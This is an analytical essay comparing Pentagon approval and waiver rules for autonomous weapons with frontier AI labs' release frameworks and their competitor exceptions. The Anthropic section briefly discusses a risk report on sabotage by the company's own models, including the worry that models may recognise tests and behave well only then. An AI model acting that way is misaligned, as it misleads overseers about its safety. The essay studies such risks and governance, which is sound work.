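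Risk to non-targets may be harder to deal with. If both armies drive the same model of tank, a sensor that recognizes only the model can't distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. The directive lets the army address this risk through the combination of the weapon's design and its "concept of employment", the plan for how troops will use it. The army could add equipment that identifies friendly vehicles, or it could leave the munition unchanged and forbid its use wherever friendly tanks operate. The second safeguard is an order to soldiers, so it works only if they know where their own tanks are.

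At the second review, the army must show results. Soldiers must have demonstrated that their training and the interface allow them to exercise appropriate judgment. Engineers must have shown that they can correct the software quickly. If the munition mistakes a tracked excavator for a tank in trials, a fix that takes a year may come too late. The army must also have a way to notice when conditions have changed since the tests, such as when the enemy starts painting its tanks differently.

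The fielding list has no separate items for the time and area limits or the risks to non-targets. Other provisions partly cover these, since the directive's general policy requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon stays within such limits, and the fielding list refers to the law of war, which protects civilians. Still, the officials who approve fielding do not have to verify separately that the finished munition keeps to its area. They can ask, but a written list is most useful when officials are busy or under pressure and might not ask.

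The list also requires less of tests for performance and reliability than of tests for reprogramming. Testing must "have demonstrated" that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough, but it need only "assess" performance and reliability under realistic conditions, in a way consistent with the harm an unintended engagement could do. On a literal reading, a weapon that does poorly in a thorough test still meets this requirement. The officials then have to decide whether the result is good enough, and the list gives them no figure to compare it with.

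### Testing, retesting and legal review

The directive's testing rules also cover exempt weapons. They require verification, which checks that engineers have built the weapon to its specification, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need. The tests must include repeated attempts to break into the weapon's software and an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that nobody designed and that may appear only when the parts work together.

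The services run most of these tests themselves. The director of operational test and evaluation, who reports to the secretary of defense, not the services, develops the standards for operational tests, which are realistic trials of a weapon before full use. The director also approves the test plans for major programs and for any others the office has chosen to oversee. A cheap drone may fall outside that oversight, in which case the service plans and runs its own operational tests, and the three approvers rely largely on evidence the applicant has produced.

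NOTUS points out that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. The directive leaves those protocols to guidance from the chief digital and AI officer, which the Pentagon can update without reissuing the directive. The approvers' list therefore requires realistic tests, but doesn't specify how many trials an applicant must run or how to choose them.

Separate rules apply to changes after the initial operational tests. Testers describe a weapon by its operating states, and a table called a state transition matrix records how it can move between them. Suppose the army's munition has four states: flying to the area, searching, attacking and breaking off. Its matrix has 16 entries (4 × 4), one for each combination of a current state and a next state. If an update adds a fifth state, in which the munition circles back for another look after losing a target, the matrix grows to 25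 entries. Testers then have nine new combinations to consider, some of which could be dangerous.

The testing director can require separate tests of each new or revised state. A change to the matrix itself may require another operational test of the whole weapon. This might happen if an update let the munition resume an attack after breaking it off, because an operator's abort command would no longer be final. In every case, testers must use the department's best methods to check that the update hasn't degraded critical safety features. The directive recommends automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible, which matters for software that engineers may change every few weeks.

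Lawyers also review the weapon. The service that wants it must have them examine whether acquiring or modifying it is consistent with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. They ask, for example, whether a treaty bans the weapon and whether troops can direct it at a military target instead of striking soldiers and civilians alike. They coordinate with the Pentagon's general counsel if the weapon goes to the three officials. Formal development can begin after a preliminary legal review, since lawyers can't fully assess a weapon whose behavior nobody has tested. The review must be complete before the weapon is fielded.

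The legal review gives lawyers a real chance to stop a weapon, but legality is only a minimum. A munition could be lawful when a careful commander uses it in an empty desert and still be too unreliable to give to thousands of soldiers. The three officials are supposed to catch that problem.

### Britain's approval by level of risk

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, sets who approves each use of AI according to its ethical risk. The document covers AI throughout the ministry, from weapons to personnel software. Staff rate the ethical risk of each use by combining the likelihood and impact of harm.

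A use rated minor or moderate needs approval only within one of the ministry's main organizations, such as the army. A use rated major needs approval from a defense-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Severe and critical ratings go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Cost doesn't determine the level, so even a cheap project can need a minister's approval. AI that applies physical force merits "special attention" under the policy, but the use of force does not by itself mean a project needs approval at the highest level.

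The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. That is a sensible measure of what the public will face, but a team that is too optimistic about its safeguards will get a lower rating and a less senior approver. The Pentagon's rule avoids this problem by sending every weapon that needs the senior review to the same three offices, however safe its sponsor thinks it is.

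JSP 936 spreads responsibility more widely than the American directive does. Each major organization in the ministry must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and all had appointed one by 2025, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Each organization's executive board must send the Second Permanent Under-Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check. JSP 936 also recommends, but does not require, an ethics manager and an independent check for large or risky projects.

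The Ministry of Defence must also safely halt an AI system's development or use if the system is causing severe harm, or if significant harm is imminent, until the ministry can manage the risk. However, the cover note describes the whole policy as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells organizations that can't yet meet it to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

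### Anthropic's Risk Reports

At Anthropic, the main document is the Risk Report. Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, 2026, its specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.

The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust,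 which said that it had five trustees with no financial interest in the company and would elect a majority of the board within four years.

So the board and the trust normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. But both must explicitly approve the report if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that its own models add little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. The extra check is well placed because every company in a race can make this argument, and if all of them accept it, nobody slows down. However, someone has to decide when the argument has played a "major role", and the policy leaves judgment calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

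A Risk Report must describe the evidence on each model's abilities and behavior, the safeguards, and the remaining risk. It must also explain whether, and why, the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on sabotage by the company's own models on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from their known misalignment (tendencies to act against their makers' intentions) is low.

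The report also lists ways the case could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would look safer than it is. Weapons testers have a related difficulty, since a real enemy will try things that the test range did not include, but an ordinary munition doesn't detect tests and change its behavior. Anthropic also included Claude's own review of the risk assessment, which is unusual because the assessment is about whether Claude can be trusted.

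Anthropic must obtain at least one full external review when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. The trust can request a review in other cases, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. A reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers may not have family or romantic ties to anyone there.

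Reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the trust, with only the redactions that the law or the company's legal rights require. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticize the company's reasoning, redactions and conduct during the review, but they can't block a release. By the time they publish, the executives may already have acted, though Anthropic says it will try to work toward finishing external reviews before the board and the trust consider a report. The reviewers judge a written argument, and the policy provides for outside tests of the model only "as appropriate".

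At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report. They may be the best-informed critics because they know how the company ran its tests. They can report suspected policy violations anonymously.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides the evidence between a Capabilities Report, which covers what a model can do and whether it has reached a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which covers the protections and how well they work. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, which advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient for release.

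OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. Outside experts test a model or its safeguards if OpenAI considers this warranted and suitable testers are available, so outside evaluators have no right to see every model before release.

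Google DeepMind bases its release decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that safeguards have reduced a model's risks to an acceptable level. Once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, the company may make it generally available only after an "appropriate" corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version of the company's framework gave three internal councils as examples. It did not specify which would decide in a given case or what would happen if they disagreed. The framework leaves the involvement of outside evaluators largely to the company.

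### Who can refuse, and how early

The Pentagon's approvers are more independent of the applicant than those at any of the three labs. An army program manager can't dismiss the under secretary for policy. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive runs the company seeking the release and also decides whether to allow it. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its makers are willing or required to withhold it when they see signs of trouble. Anthropic's policy relies on two people being willing to withhold a model, and Amodei, as chief executive, is one of them.

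At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer gives approval alongside the chief executive, but the officer is on the company's staff, and the policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree. Google DeepMind uses councils, which makes a decision less dependent on one executive, though the council members are also inside the company.

Similar numbers of people can refuse a project in each system, but it matters whether the project needs their consent or only has to avoid their objection. A weapon can't proceed until all three Pentagon officials approve it, whereas an OpenAI release goes ahead unless the board overturns the chief executive's decision. A board member who doubts a model must therefore persuade colleagues to reverse that decision, perhaps after a launch date has been announced. An under secretary with the same doubts can hold off signing while the sponsor answers more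 questions. Anthropic requires its board's consent in advance only when marginal risk is a major part of the case.

The Pentagon also has an earlier gate, before full engineering work starts. None of the three labs requires an equivalent approval before every large training run. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development decisions, and the August report describes a review before models go into internal use, but most of the expensive training is done by then. OpenAI's rules for its Critical level can interrupt work on a model, but only once someone has reason to think the model is that capable.

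Anthropic's first policy came closer to an early gate. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In the current version, the firmest promises to delay depend on competitors. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments. In other circumstances, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, but does not promise to.

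Anthropic's standard for proceeding is harder to pin down than the Pentagon's. Anthropic has to explain why a model's benefits justify its risks, and what its competitors are doing can affect the answer. The three Pentagon officials must verify the same seven points whatever China or Russia is building, although they surely think about both. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind asks whether a safety case is adequate. A reader can't tell in advance from any of the three labs' standards which models would fail.

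### Can "appropriate" and "sufficient" stop anything?

A skeptic could say the Pentagon's standard is not much better. The officials must verify "appropriate levels of human judgment", testing to a "sufficient" standard, and "adequate" training, but an official who wants to approve a weapon can call almost anything appropriate, and nobody can prove otherwise. On this view, the fourteen points only make a political decision look technical.

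The usual reply is that no single standard could fit every weapon. Kallenborn made the point to Breaking Defense by asking how risk and defensive value differ between an undersea drone that hunts submarines, a huge swarm and a robot dog with a gun. Few civilians are underwater, so a submarine hunter can search a large area with little danger to them, while the robot dog may have to work in a street full of people. Requiring a person to approve each shot would be excessive for the submarine hunter and perhaps too little for the robot dog. Horowitz told NOTUS that the current directive was drafted to adapt to new technologies, which would be difficult if it were full of numbers.

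Numerical standards would also require expensive testing. To be 95 percent confident that a weapon makes a certain kind of error in fewer than one engagement in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without such an error, because a weapon with exactly that error rate would have about a 5 percent chance of passing them all (0.999 to the power of 3,000). A hundred trials without an error would only rule out error rates above about 3 percent. A navy can simulate thousands of missile attacks to test a ship's gun, but an army can't fire 3,000 costly munitions to test one software update. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble combat, but an enemy will try to create conditions that the trials didn't cover.

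The labs have had trouble with precise standards too. Anthropic says it found specific lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid". It revised its definition of the automated research threshold in April and July 2026, and admits the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

These are good reasons not to put one number in the directive, but they don't rule out setting numbers for a particular weapon. At the first review, the officials could require the army to state its pass marks, such as the highest acceptable rate of attacks on the wrong vehicle in a given kind of terrain, and hold it to them at the second. The army would then have to choose the marks before it had spent years on the munition and before it knew the results. The directive allows this. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities that include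 "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but it doesn't make such thresholds a condition of either approval.

JSP 936 also makes a flexible standard more concrete in another way. Where AI replaces people or older software, the Ministry of Defence requires project teams to consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be appropriate to show that the new system is at least as good overall. The army could compare its munition with a human crew attacking the same kind of target, instead of arguing about what "sufficient" means in the abstract. The comparison helps less when a weapon does something no crew could do, which is often why autonomous weapons are attractive.

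Some of the Pentagon's points are also fairly hard to fudge, such as whether the lawyers have completed their review and whether an operator can switch the weapon off. The skeptic's objection is strongest on human judgment and acceptable error, where the decision matters most, because the wording there constrains only an official who already wants to be strict. Written reasons would help, since a later official or an inspector could compare decisions and ask why the same level of judgment was appropriate in one case but not in another. The directive requires the three officials to verify their points, but not to explain in writing how they reached their conclusions. Anthropic's policy, though flexible, does require the company to publish its reasons, with redactions.

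## Waivers and exceptions

A weapon that fits none of the exemptions can still skip the senior review if the deputy secretary of defense grants a waiver. The labs' safety frameworks have no single clause like this, but several smaller ones let a company accept weaker or different safeguards. The most important of these depend on what competitors are doing.

### The waiver in paragraph 4.2

Under the 2023 directive, any one of four officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need": the under secretaries for policy, for research and engineering, and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A general who wants a waiver for a weapon has to persuade one of them to request it.

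The four officials who can ask for a waiver are all reviewers at one stage or the other, so one of them can use a waiver to get past a colleague's objection. Suppose the under secretary for policy won't approve the army's tank-hunting munition because its sensor can't distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. The vice chairman, who wants the munition in the field, can ask for a waiver without the under secretary's agreement. Normally three officials have to consent, but a waiver requires only the official who asks for it and the deputy secretary. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment can even ask for a waiver of the first review, despite having no vote in it.

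The deputy secretary may waive either round of review or both, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). The waiver removes the three approvals and the points that the officials would have verified, but the directive's other requirements stay in force. The army must still test the munition under realistic conditions, design it to allow appropriate human judgment and certify that its operators have been trained. The limits on time and area also survive, because they appear in the directive's general policy as well as on the officials' list. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, reads those limits as a bar on fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. (Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the original directive.)

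A waiver therefore leaves the army with the same duties but removes the review that would have checked whether it carried them out. If the munition is too cheap to fall under the testing director's oversight, perhaps nobody outside the army has to look at the test results before soldiers receive it.

The directive doesn't define "urgent military need" or set an expiry date for waivers. It doesn't require the deputy secretary to attach conditions, such as a limit on how many munitions the army may buy or where it may use them. It also doesn't require the three officials to review the weapon once the emergency is over. The deputy secretary could add these safeguards, but without them, a munition fielded quickly for a six-month campaign could stay in the arsenal for decades without a senior review.

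Read literally, the directive could send a waived munition to the three officials after a software update, if someone in the army counts the update as a modification. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review only if it differs substantially from the original. But if the officials have never approved the weapon, any autonomous modification needs the senior review unless an exemption applies.

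The directive also doesn't require officials to explain a waiver in writing or publish it. This is odd, because the department requires them to record twice any decision that a weapon is exempt. Scharre describes that record as a new box to check in the purchasing process, which has no equivalent step for waivers. Congress has separately required the department to tell it about waivers.

### How the 2012 version differed

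The original waiver was also one sentence long, but the Department of Defense changed almost every part of it in 2023.

| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, "and" the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Any one of three under secretaries "or" the vice chairman |
| Ground | "Urgent military operational need" | "Urgent military need" |
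| What the waiver lifts | The section listing what officials must check before each approval | That section, and the separate paragraph requiring the approvals |
| Legal review | Expressly outside the waiver | Not mentioned in the waiver |

The change from "and" to "or" may matter most. The 2012 wording could mean that all three reviewers had to request a waiver together, or that each could request one alone. If they had to ask together, a waiver could save time but couldn't overcome a refusal, because the reviewer who refused would have had to join the request. The 2023 wording makes clear that any one reviewer can ask.

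The 2012 waiver also didn't mention a separate paragraph in the directive's main text that required the three officials to approve the weapon. Read literally, the waiver let the officials skip their checks, but they still had to sign. The 2023 waiver explicitly lifts the equivalent requirement.

Without the word "operational", the phrase "urgent military need" more easily covers a peacetime race to build a weapon before a rival does. The old phrase at least suggested forces with a mission to carry out, and the Pentagon has a separate directive on meeting the "urgent operational needs" of combatant commanders. Neither version of Directive 3000.09 defines its phrase, so there is no fixed test, and the change affects only what a sponsor can plausibly argue.

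### Whether lawyers must still review the weapon

The 2023 waiver doesn't lift the requirement for legal review. The deputy secretary can waive the section that contains two points about legal review, but another part of the directive, which the waiver doesn't cover, requires the services to have lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to acquire or modify.

Other rules require the same thing. The department has reviewed weapons under the law of war as a matter of policy since 1974, and Directive 5000.01 requires it today, according to Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*. In answers to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Department of Defense lawyers explained that an authorized attorney must conduct the review, though department policy doesn't prescribe one particular formal procedure. Directive 5000.01 was still on the Department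 of War's *DoW Directives*, the official list, in mid-August 2026, as were the directive on the law of war program and the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.)

A waiver can still weaken the legal check. Without the senior review, nobody has to confirm that lawyers finished a preliminary review before formal development began, and the specific requirement to coordinate with the Pentagon's general counsel before each approval no longer applies. The army's lawyers might then be the only ones to examine the munition closely. A deputy secretary cannot waive the treaties and statutes those lawyers apply, but the duty to hold the review comes from department policy, which the department's leaders can change.

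### The case against the waiver, and the case for it

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called the waiver a "loophole within this loophole" in their *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). They considered the senior review the first loophole, because they read the directive as a temporary ban on lethal force by fully autonomous weapons, which three officials could lift case by case. That reading was generous to the directive, since a rule that requires approval isn't a ban, but their objection to the waiver doesn't depend on it. They warned that the waiver could let weapons go ahead without some of the testing and design safeguards, on an undefined ground that could be interpreted broadly.

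After the 2023 rewrite, Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic found the waiver still in place and asked the department to limit use of the waiver and make its reviews transparent. The clinic complained separately that there was little transparency about how the department had used the process. The two groups also noted that the directive allows autonomous weapons that target people, subject to a review that officials can waive. This is the waiver's most serious gap. No exemption covers such weapons, so a waiver is the only lawful way for one to avoid review by the three officials, and paragraph 4.2 does not distinguish weapons that target people from those that attack radar dishes.

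The case for a waiver is that delay can also kill people. Wood and Hamilton describe Ukrainian forces adapting drones, software and electronic warfare within days. A military that retrains its models on new battlefield data may have a new version before testers finish evaluating the old one. If an enemy learns to jam the army's current munitions and a more autonomous one would still work, soldiers may die while three officials wait for a complete file. The directive gives those officials no deadline, so without a waiver one of them could block an urgently needed weapon by not acting on it.

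But Wood and Hamilton don't recommend skipping reviews. They argue that many rules that look unnecessary exist because of past accidents, some of them deadly, and that cutting bureaucracy can't make machine learning easy to test quickly. The waiver can't either, since the testing requirements stay in force. It saves only the time needed to prepare an application and get three signatures. If the three officials can meet within a few days in an emergency, that saving is small, and the waiver would mainly be used to get past a reviewer who isn't satisfied.

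One proposed alternative to waivers is to place legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, where they could comment on a design as it develops. A problem found at the end of development may force engineers to redo every version built on the flawed design, so earlier advice could save more time than a waiver would. But the companies could ignore the advisers, and someone would still need the power to refuse the finished weapon.

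Claims of urgency could also become routine. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which argues for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal force, quotes the secretary of war's call to adopt AI at "wartime speed". If the department treats its normal pace as a wartime one, almost any sponsor can claim an urgent need. Wartime is also when mistakes with these weapons are most likely to hurt people. Patriot air-defense launchers fired in error in 2003, according to Breaking Defense, even though the Patriot was already an established system.

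### A waiver with a paper trail

The US government has written a more careful waiver than the one in Directive 3000.09. It was part of the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which the Biden administration issued in October 2024 alongside a presidential memorandum. The framework set minimum practices, such as testing and risk assessment, for high-impact uses of AI by national security agencies. It didn't replace the directive's waiver, and the government has since rescinded both the framework and the memorandum.

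Under the framework, an agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more of the practices for a specific AI application. The officer first had to determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its particular setting, that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, or would unacceptably impede critical operations or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer had to keep a central record of waivers and report them upward with the reasons, and could revoke a waiver at any time.

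A rule like this would require someone to write down which requirement the army wanted to skip for its munition and why skipping it was less dangerous than waiting. The reason might be that testing against decoys would take another four months and the army expected an attack within two. A later official could check whether the attack came and revoke the waiver if it didn't. Paragraph 4.2 allows the deputy secretary to handle waivers this way but doesn't require it.

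The 2024 design had weaknesses too. The phrase "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" is imprecise, and a determined agency could probably have used it to justify many waivers. A chief AI officer is also more junior than the deputy secretary of defense and is partly responsible for promoting the use of AI. The best rule would probably require a senior decision-maker, as the directive does, and written reasons, as the framework does.

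### When a competitor is less careful

The labs' most important exceptions concern competitors, and OpenAI's is the most explicit. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

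Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99 of every 100 dangerous requests about biology, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose filters block 60. OpenAI might let its own figure fall to 90, reasoning that an attacker would use the competitor's model anyway, but it couldn't go below 60. The least careful developer therefore sets the minimum that the clause allows.

The argument also depends on the competitor's model staying available. If the competitor repairs its filters a month later, OpenAI's model becomes the easier one to misuse, and the extra risk is no longer small. The argument is stronger when the competitor has published its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

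The clause doesn't name a separate decision-maker, so the chief executive or a delegate decides, as with any release. But competitors can affect the outcome without anyone invoking the clause. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a release. If the group decides that ordinary safeguards are enough because of a competitor's release, OpenAI hasn't formally lowered its requirements and has no adjustment to announce.

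Anthropic made its policy's competitor exception much easier to use between September 2023 and October 2024. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would have acted only in consultation with governments and made its case public as far as possible. By October 2024, it could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic promised that if it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

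Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy considers competitors through marginal risk analysis, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can use in any Risk Report. The argument about competitors is now part of ordinary risk assessment. It is more visible because Anthropic publishes the reports, but also easier to use because nobody has to declare an emergency.

Uncertainty about competitors has opposite effects at the two companies. OpenAI must confirm what a competitor has done before it relaxes its safeguards, so they stay in place while it is unsure. Anthropic's strongest commitment to delay a model applies only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, so if it is unsure, it doesn't need an exception to proceed.

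Google DeepMind's position was vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company recommended some protections for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one developer adopted them. It warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company didn't say how many others would have to do so, or promise to announce if it changed its plans for this reason.

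### Interim measures and "sufficient" safeguards

Some exceptions let a lab replace one safeguard with another. Anthropic's October 2024 policy covered models that turned out to need stronger protections than the company could put in place at once. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve faster or simpler interim measures, as long as they gave the same level of assurance. For example, Anthropic could have blocked certain answers or sent questions about biology to a less capable model. If no interim measure was good enough, the company promised to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold.

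This exception is better than paragraph 4.2 in one respect, because it changed only how the standard could be met. A Pentagon equivalent would let the army field its munition before engineers had fixed the sensor, but only in areas where no friendly tanks could be present. The weakness of the lab's exception was that the two executives who judged whether the substitute was equally good also wanted to keep the product on sale.

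The labs have less need for a waiver clause under their current rules. Anthropic now mostly asks for an argument that risk is acceptable, and OpenAI's framework lists safeguards largely as examples. When a rule doesn't require a particular safeguard, nobody needs permission to leave it out. OpenAI used this freedom cautiously in August 2026, when it restricted GPT-6 Astra before it had settled its requirements for the Critical level. A less cautious company could use the same freedom to decide that lighter measures were sufficient.

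An advantage of a formal waiver is that someone has to request it and someone has to grant it, so an investigator can later find out who they were. When an executive instead judges that safeguards are sufficient, the written record of a lenient decision looks the same as that of a strict one.

### A sponsor who says a rival will be first

Suppose the army needs nine more months to test a tank-hunting munition and learns that an adversary will field a similar one in four. The munition fits no exemption, and the news doesn't change that. None of the points the three officials must consider concerns rivals either. An official worried about the race could still accept weaker evidence as "sufficient", but all three would have to agree.

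If one of them refuses, the army can make its case to the vice chairman, who asks for a waiver. The deputy secretary must then decide whether losing a four-month race is an urgent military need, and the directive doesn't require that troops already be in danger. With a waiver, the army could field the munition without the three approvals. It would still have to test the munition rigorously and realistically, but it would largely decide for itself whether four months of tests met that standard. The directive would require no records beyond the army's own test and legal records. The only others would be whatever document the deputy secretary chose to sign and the notice to Congress.

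Suppose a product manager at OpenAI says that a competitor will release a comparable model next month with weaker safeguards. The competitor clause doesn't apply to a prediction, because OpenAI has to confirm that the other company has already acted. The manager would do better to argue that the planned safeguards are sufficient. If the chief executive agreed, OpenAI would publish its usual safety report, and readers might never learn that the competitor was discussed.

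At Anthropic, the same manager's argument could go into a Risk Report as marginal risk analysis, although a competitor's future model would support it less well than one already on sale. The board and the trust would have to approve the report if the executives relied heavily on the argument, but would receive the decision afterward if the executives described it as a minor consideration. Either way, the reasoning should appear in the published report unless Anthropic redacts it, and employees who receive the full report could compare it with the published one.

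The forecast might also be wrong. If the adversary's munition turns out to be two years away, the directive doesn't require anyone to reopen the army's waiver. Anthropic, by contrast, would have to publish another Risk Report within six months, where it would be hard to repeat a claim about a competitor that never released its model.

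## How the rules get rewritten

A sponsor who can't get a reviewer's approval may try to change the rule that gives the reviewer power. In the hospital example, the surgeon who wants the robot has no say over the purchasing rules. If the surgeon could rewrite them, the safety officer's refusal would stand only until the next revision.

Insiders can rewrite the rules at both the Pentagon and the labs, but their interests differ. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists the office of the under secretary for policy as its originator. That under secretary is one of the three reviewers, so a reviewer's staff produced the 2023 text. The army could only press for changes. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive who wants a release also runs the company that writes the framework.

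### What the Pentagon changed in 2023

Scharre calls the January 2023 text the first major update since 2012, but Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, told reporters that it made "minor clarifications and refinements", according to Inside Defense. In May 2022, during the revision, he told Breaking Defense that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound. The table lists the main changes, except those to the waiver.

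| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer for acquisition or engineering | Under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics in both rounds | Under secretary for research and engineering before development, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding |
| Supervised weapons defending a base with people in it | Exempt if located with those people | Exempt at a distance too, if part of a networked defense |
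| Supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt |
| Semi-autonomous weapons that also have an autonomous mode | No explicit rule | Senior review, unless another exemption applies |
| Modified versions of approved weapons | No explicit rule | New senior review if the differences are substantial |
| "Specific target group" | Undefined | A discrete group, such as one formation of tanks |
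| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as intended | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| The department's AI ethical principles | Not yet written | Binding on weapons that use AI |
| Where a sponsor applies | Not stated | Under secretary for policy |
| Flow chart and working group | None | Both added |

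The reviewers changed largely because of a reorganization, rather than anything to do with weapons. In 2018 the department split its acquisition and technology office in two, so the directive had to divide the old under secretary's duties between the two successors.

The department's 2020 AI principles require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in ways they didn't intend. Before 2023, it was unclear how these principles applied to autonomous weapons. The new text also calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. That is difficult with deep learning, which took off at about the time Carter signed the original directive and is now the method behind most image recognition.

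The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to a "human operator", while the 2023 version refers only to an "operator". The change does not allow one machine to supervise another, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

The main parts of the directive survived, including the definition of an autonomous weapon, the two rounds of three approvals, and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." American diplomats had made that phrase central to their position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and Scharre writes that changing it would have been very significant.

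### Easier to pass, or harder?

Some of the changes eased the requirements on sponsors. Under the 2012 text, the navy needed senior approval to put a supervised missile defense system, such as Aegis, on an uncrewed vessel. It has not needed that approval since January 2023. The old rule kept people close to a supervised weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. A remote operator needs a working network connection to shut it down.

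Scharre notes that the standard for testing also became softer, changing from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence". The new wording is more honest, since no number of trials can ensure that a weapon will work in a future battle, but it also gives a reviewer who wants to approve a weapon more room to do so.

The procedure also became easier to follow. The old directive described a review but didn't explain how to start one or whom to ask whether a weapon needed it. A program manager in 2015 might have dropped an autonomous design because the path to approval was unclear. The new directive provides an address for applications, a chart and a group to consult, and makes the under secretary for policy responsible for further guidance.

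Other changes made the rules stricter. The 2012 directive didn't define "specific target group", so the army could have argued that all tanks of one model formed such a group. Its tank-hunting munition would then have been semi-autonomous and therefore exempt. The 2023 definition rules out that argument, and Scharre considers it the most significant clarification in the text.

At the review, officials would also check the munition's search area, its risk to non-targets, whether it can be reprogrammed quickly and how it will be monitored after fielding. The 2012 text didn't include these checks. The testing rules now apply however a service buys its weapons, so it can't avoid them by quickly buying a few hundred prototypes.

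The revision therefore loosened the rules for some weapons and tightened them for others. Supervised defenses for robotic vehicles no longer needed review, while weapons that hunt for their own targets became harder to exempt. For weapons that would have been reviewed anyway, the application became simpler but the list of checks grew longer. If approvals rose after 2023, that wouldn't by itself show that standards had fallen, because sponsors may have learned how to apply. Outsiders would need to see the cases to know which explanation was right, and the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about them, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

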